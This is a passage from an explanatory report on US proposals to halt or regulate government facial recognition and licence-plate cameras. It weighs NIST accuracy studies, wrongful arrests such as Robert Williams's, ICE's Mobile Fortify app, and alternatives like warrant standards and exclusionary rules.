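Another Republican bill, like hers, uses federal money as leverage. It would withhold federal money from municipalities that spend federal funds on Flock, red-light or speed cameras, according to *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* (King, 2026). It is broader than the Ban Flock Act because it also covers red-light and speed cameras, which exist to catch traffic offences. But a city could apparently keep its cameras by paying for them itself, so the bill is narrower in that respect and the headline's "ban" is too strong.

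Representative Greg Steube of Florida has proposed the FLAFO Act. The title of his office's announcement, *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless 'Flock Safety' Surveillance*, suggests that his main concern is warrantless searches. A warrant rule would let police keep using the cameras with a judge's approval, whereas the Ban Flock Act would bar federal agencies from using them at all.

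By 10 November, lawmakers from both parties were backing at least nine bills on plate readers, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). The outlet also reported that a federal judge ruled in October that the technology amounted to dragnet surveillance, which added urgency to the effort. Like the Moratorium Act, each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

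## How well do the reasons for a halt stand up?

Supporters of a halt mainly argue that face searches lead to false accusations, and that they give the government too much power even when they identify the right person. More accurate software weakens the first argument but strengthens the second.

### What NIST found in 2019

A month before the Oversight Committee's third hearing, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how error rates differ between groups of people. The study tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were mugshots, visa and immigration application photos, and pictures taken at border crossings.

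False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With the good-quality application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos matter, though the study did not test causes.

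The algorithms also differed greatly. In the one-to-many search test, most produced more false matches for African American women, but some of the most accurate had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. This evidence was narrower because the test used a single FBI set of 1.6 million mugshots, according to NIST's summary.

Both sides simplified these results. Whittaker told the committee that some systems were 100 times less accurate for Black and Asian people, but that factor applies to one type of error in some algorithms. The Security Industry Association (2020) stressed that the technology worked far better across racial groups than people had been told. Its lobbyist, Jake Parker, testified that only four of 116 one-to-one algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. But even a 1% rate would produce 100,000 wrong candidates when police search a database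 of 10 million.

Parker had a better point about investigations in which the software always returns a fixed number of candidates. Grother and colleagues called differences in the false match rate "immaterial" in such searches. But they added that the outcome then depends on the human reviewer, and cited evidence that people's ability to compare faces varies and is often poor.

### The latest results

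The software has improved a lot since then. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, demonstrated this in a set of slides from June, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). He put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search photo showed him in full profile. In August the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshot identities and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

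According to the slides, a search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds "100% of the time" if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. Police often can't ensure that the person is in the database, because they don't know who they are looking for, and photos from shop cameras are often of poor quality. Grother also warns that very small, blurry images can produce a high similarity score for the wrong person, so a bad photo can cause a false match as well as a miss.

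Large differences between groups remain in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes tests using a database of border photos of about 350,000 people. NIST measured how often a search for someone not in the database still produced a match above the threshold. This rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women in one example, and 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women in another. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

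The make-up of the database explains only a little of this. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so the software had more chances to make a mistake with them, but nowhere near 200 times as many. It held fewer than half as many West African women, so their 19-fold gap probably understates the software's difficulty with their faces. NIST warns that the figures do not carry over to other databases.

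NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that false matches occur mainly because two people look alike, and that they occur even with excellent photos. One reason false match rates differ between demographic groups may be that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

In January 2020, Representative Mark Meadows predicted that "the false positives will be eliminated within months". Nearly six years later, false positives remained, but agencies could choose software with much smaller gaps. Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the committee that most large government contracts already went to the top performers. Whittaker replied that the public had no record of which algorithms agencies used. The remaining gaps are therefore a good reason to make agencies disclose and test their software, but a weaker reason to stop every search.

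### From a photo to an arrest

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to facial recognition as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area:

1. In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit while a security camera was recording.
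2. The Michigan State Police searched for the thief's face using a still from the video. An expired driver's licence photo of Williams came ninth on the candidate list.
3. Detroit police put Williams's licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the video, but she picked Williams.
4. On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

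The line-up added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had searched a huge collection of photos for people who resembled the man in the video. Someone who had seen only that video and was asked to choose from six faces, one of them picked by the software for its resemblance, was likely to make the same mistake.

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former police officer, told the January hearing that "Recognition is the beginning of an investigation". Before facial recognition, he said, officers passed crime-scene images around the station, hoping somebody would know the suspect. The comparison is fair, because people also misidentify suspects and a halt would send the police back to such methods. But a database of millions of faces is much more likely than the few thousand an officer knows to include someone else who looks like the suspect.

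At the same hearing, six days after Williams's arrest, Representative Brenda Lawrence of Michigan said that Detroit's police chief had promised never to let a trial rest solely on facial recognition. Williams's case never reached trial, so the promise would not have helped him. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to stricter rules that would probably have prevented his arrest, including a ban on arrests based only on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one.

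Other errors have done more harm. The Federation of American Scientists describes a man who spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

The nine known cases are few compared with the nearly 3,000 arrests that New York police alone had made with facial recognition by 2019, but nine is a minimum because defendants often never learn that the police ran a search. These numbers aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would require knowing how many searches led the police to the wrong person. The known cases show that serious harm happens and that officers have skipped basic checks, but they cannot show that facial recognition causes more wrongful arrests than the methods it replaces.

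### Face scans by immigration agents

Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app used by immigration agents, raises the problem of government power more directly. If CBP's service finds a match, the agent can see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration records, such as a deportation order. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, later reported that the app could draw on about 200 million images.

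Searching such a large database requires an extremely low false match rate. At one false match in 10 million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would produce 20 wrong candidates. Limiting wrong candidates to one in every hundred searches would require a rate of about one in 20 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because real systems do not always compare every pair of images separately. A close-up from a phone is usually much better than a still from a shop camera, which works in the app's favour.

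In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. If it gave a wrong name once in every 1,000 scans, that would be about 100 wrong names. The true rate may be higher or lower. 404 Media reported that same month that the app had returned two different wrong names for one woman detained in Oregon.

How agents use a match matters as much as how often matches are wrong. Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If so, a citizen whom the app misidentifies may have no quick way to correct the error. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document that 404 Media published in 2025, people could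 not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

The department has defended the app as a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status. It says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold, searches only limited CBP immigration data and does not collect material from social media. In early 2026 it added that no court had restricted the app's use. A high threshold reduces false matches, but outsiders cannot judge by how much without knowing the resulting error rate. The other assurances respond to a charge of indiscriminate data collection, but leave open whether an agent should be able to identify a stranger in the street without a warrant.

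CBP also released a related app, Mobile Identify, in November 2025 for local police whom ICE has deputised for immigration work. According to 404 Media, it indicated whether the officer should contact ICE but did not show the scanned person's name. The app disappeared from Google's app store the following month. If CBP offered it again, it would let many more officers scan faces, which the Moratorium Act would prevent.

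Democrats have continued to press ICE over such tools. Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held a shadow hearing on its use of technology on 15 July, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026). A shadow hearing is unofficial, is usually held by members who do not control a committee, and cannot compel witnesses to appear.

### Would accurate software be acceptable?

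Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia warned fellow Democrats in January 2020 against "continuously citing the false IDs", according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform transcript. If false matches were their whole case, he asked, "what will we say when it becomes 95 percent accurate?" He thought the technology raised concerns however well it worked. Grother's results suggest he was right to warn against relying on false matches.

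Whittaker agreed that "ensuring accuracy will not make it safe". Her example was the reported police searches for protesters in Baltimore, which would have given people a reason to stay away from the next protest even if every match had been correct. Several Republicans shared this worry. Representative Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin asked about scans at gun shows and Trump rallies, and Meadows said he was more concerned about the government identifying people correctly and misusing the result.

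Parker replied that his industry had no interest in helping the government conduct mass surveillance of lawful activity and that he had seen no evidence that anyone intended it. Mobile Fortify weakens that reply because it lets agents identify people in public on a large scale, whether or not those people consent, although it is not a network of cameras that tracks everybody.

Improved accuracy is an objection to only one reason for a halt, that the technology makes mistakes. It doesn't address the objection to surveillance, at least for searches of crowds and passers-by. It is a stronger argument against halting one-to-one passport checks, where travellers expect to prove who they are and the result need not reveal anything new about them.

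### Missing children and urgent searches

A halt would most clearly hurt people in cases like child trafficking. Parker said that investigators had used facial recognition in almost 40,000 trafficking cases in North America and identified 9,000 missing children and more than 10,000 traffickers. He also said that New York detectives had used it to identify, within an hour, a man who caused a bomb scare by leaving rice cookers in a subway station.

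Representative Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, a Republican and former defence lawyer, said that if a girl went missing on the National Mall he would want the police to use any technology they had. But he also asked about such successes, "how many people were stopped?" He compared face searches to police drug dogs. If a dog signals that a car contains drugs and the officer finds none, the mistake never enters the dog's training record, so the dog looks more reliable than it is. Parker's figures likewise count successes but don't show how many innocent people the searches led to, or how many of the children the police would have found anyway.

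Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan said that she had watched Detroit police compare a suspect with more than 170 possible matches, and that the software had matched a male suspect with a woman.

Still, a total halt has a serious drawback even if the benefits are only partly real. Under the Moratorium Act, the FBI could not search for a missing child's face even with a judge's approval. That makes the objection strong against a halt without exceptions. But Congress could write an exception for emergencies without allowing routine searches, live surveillance or street scans by immigration agents, so the objection is weak against a halt on most uses.

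Many of the benefits that witnesses listed come from private use, which the bill would not affect. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, mentioned banks preventing fraud, hospitals checking patients' identities and tools that help blind people recognise others. His example of faster airport queues is relevant where federal agencies do the scanning, and is a reason to exempt voluntary one-to-one checks.

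### Could rules replace a halt?

This objection challenges the halt itself, because good rules might prevent most of the harm and keep the useful searches. Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, called San Francisco's ban an "understandable overreaction" at the first hearing. He criticised police secrecy and wanted laws, public accountability and standards for the technology.

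Ferguson's proposal was the most detailed. As the House Committee on Oversight and Reform transcript from May 2019 records, the strict warrants he wanted for targeted searches would rest on a "probable cause plus" standard. Probable cause is the level of suspicion that police need for an ordinary search warrant. Under Ferguson's version, an officer would also have to:

- swear to the grounds for suspicion in an affidavit
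- show that the police had taken care to avoid collecting other people's faces
- document the search

The standard would apply to stored photos as well as live video. It would rule out most scans like those made with Mobile Fortify, since an agent who stops a stranger rarely has a sworn statement ready.

But a warrant rule might not have protected Robert Williams. The police had a video of a man stealing watches, so they could probably have met Ferguson's standard for the search. They then made the mistake of treating a poor match as a strong enough lead for a line-up. A warrant rule would need to come with something like Detroit's limits on arrests.

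Testing requirements have a similar gap. Castro wanted minimum accuracy standards for any system the government buys. Those would keep out the worst products, but Charles Romine of NIST told the committee that his institute tests algorithms, not the systems agencies use in the field. Garvie had given an extreme example of what those tests miss. New York police once searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought a beer thief looked like him.

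Any rule also needs a penalty for breaking it. Armstrong pointed out that courts can exclude drugs or a gun found in an illegal search but cannot suppress a person's identity, so a suspect whom the police identified illegally may still face trial. He wanted Congress to pass an exclusionary rule for facial recognition. The Moratorium Act already includes a rule barring illegally obtained evidence, which Congress could keep even if it replaced the halt with a warrant requirement.

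Jim Jordan proposed a freeze instead. He wanted federal agencies to report which systems they used and how, and until Congress had the answers, he said, "let's not expand it". This would have disrupted little, because agencies could have kept the tools they had. It would also have allowed the FBI's existing searches to continue and placed no limits on city police. But if Congress had passed such a freeze in 2020 and kept it in place, federal agencies would have needed congressional approval to use Mobile Fortify.

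Together, Ferguson's warrant standard, Detroit's limits on arrests and Armstrong's exclusionary rule make a reasonable case against a permanent ban on targeted searches. They are less persuasive against a temporary halt, because Congress has not enacted them. A halt would put the burden of getting a law passed on the agencies that want to search, whereas without a halt the searches continue while critics wait for rules.
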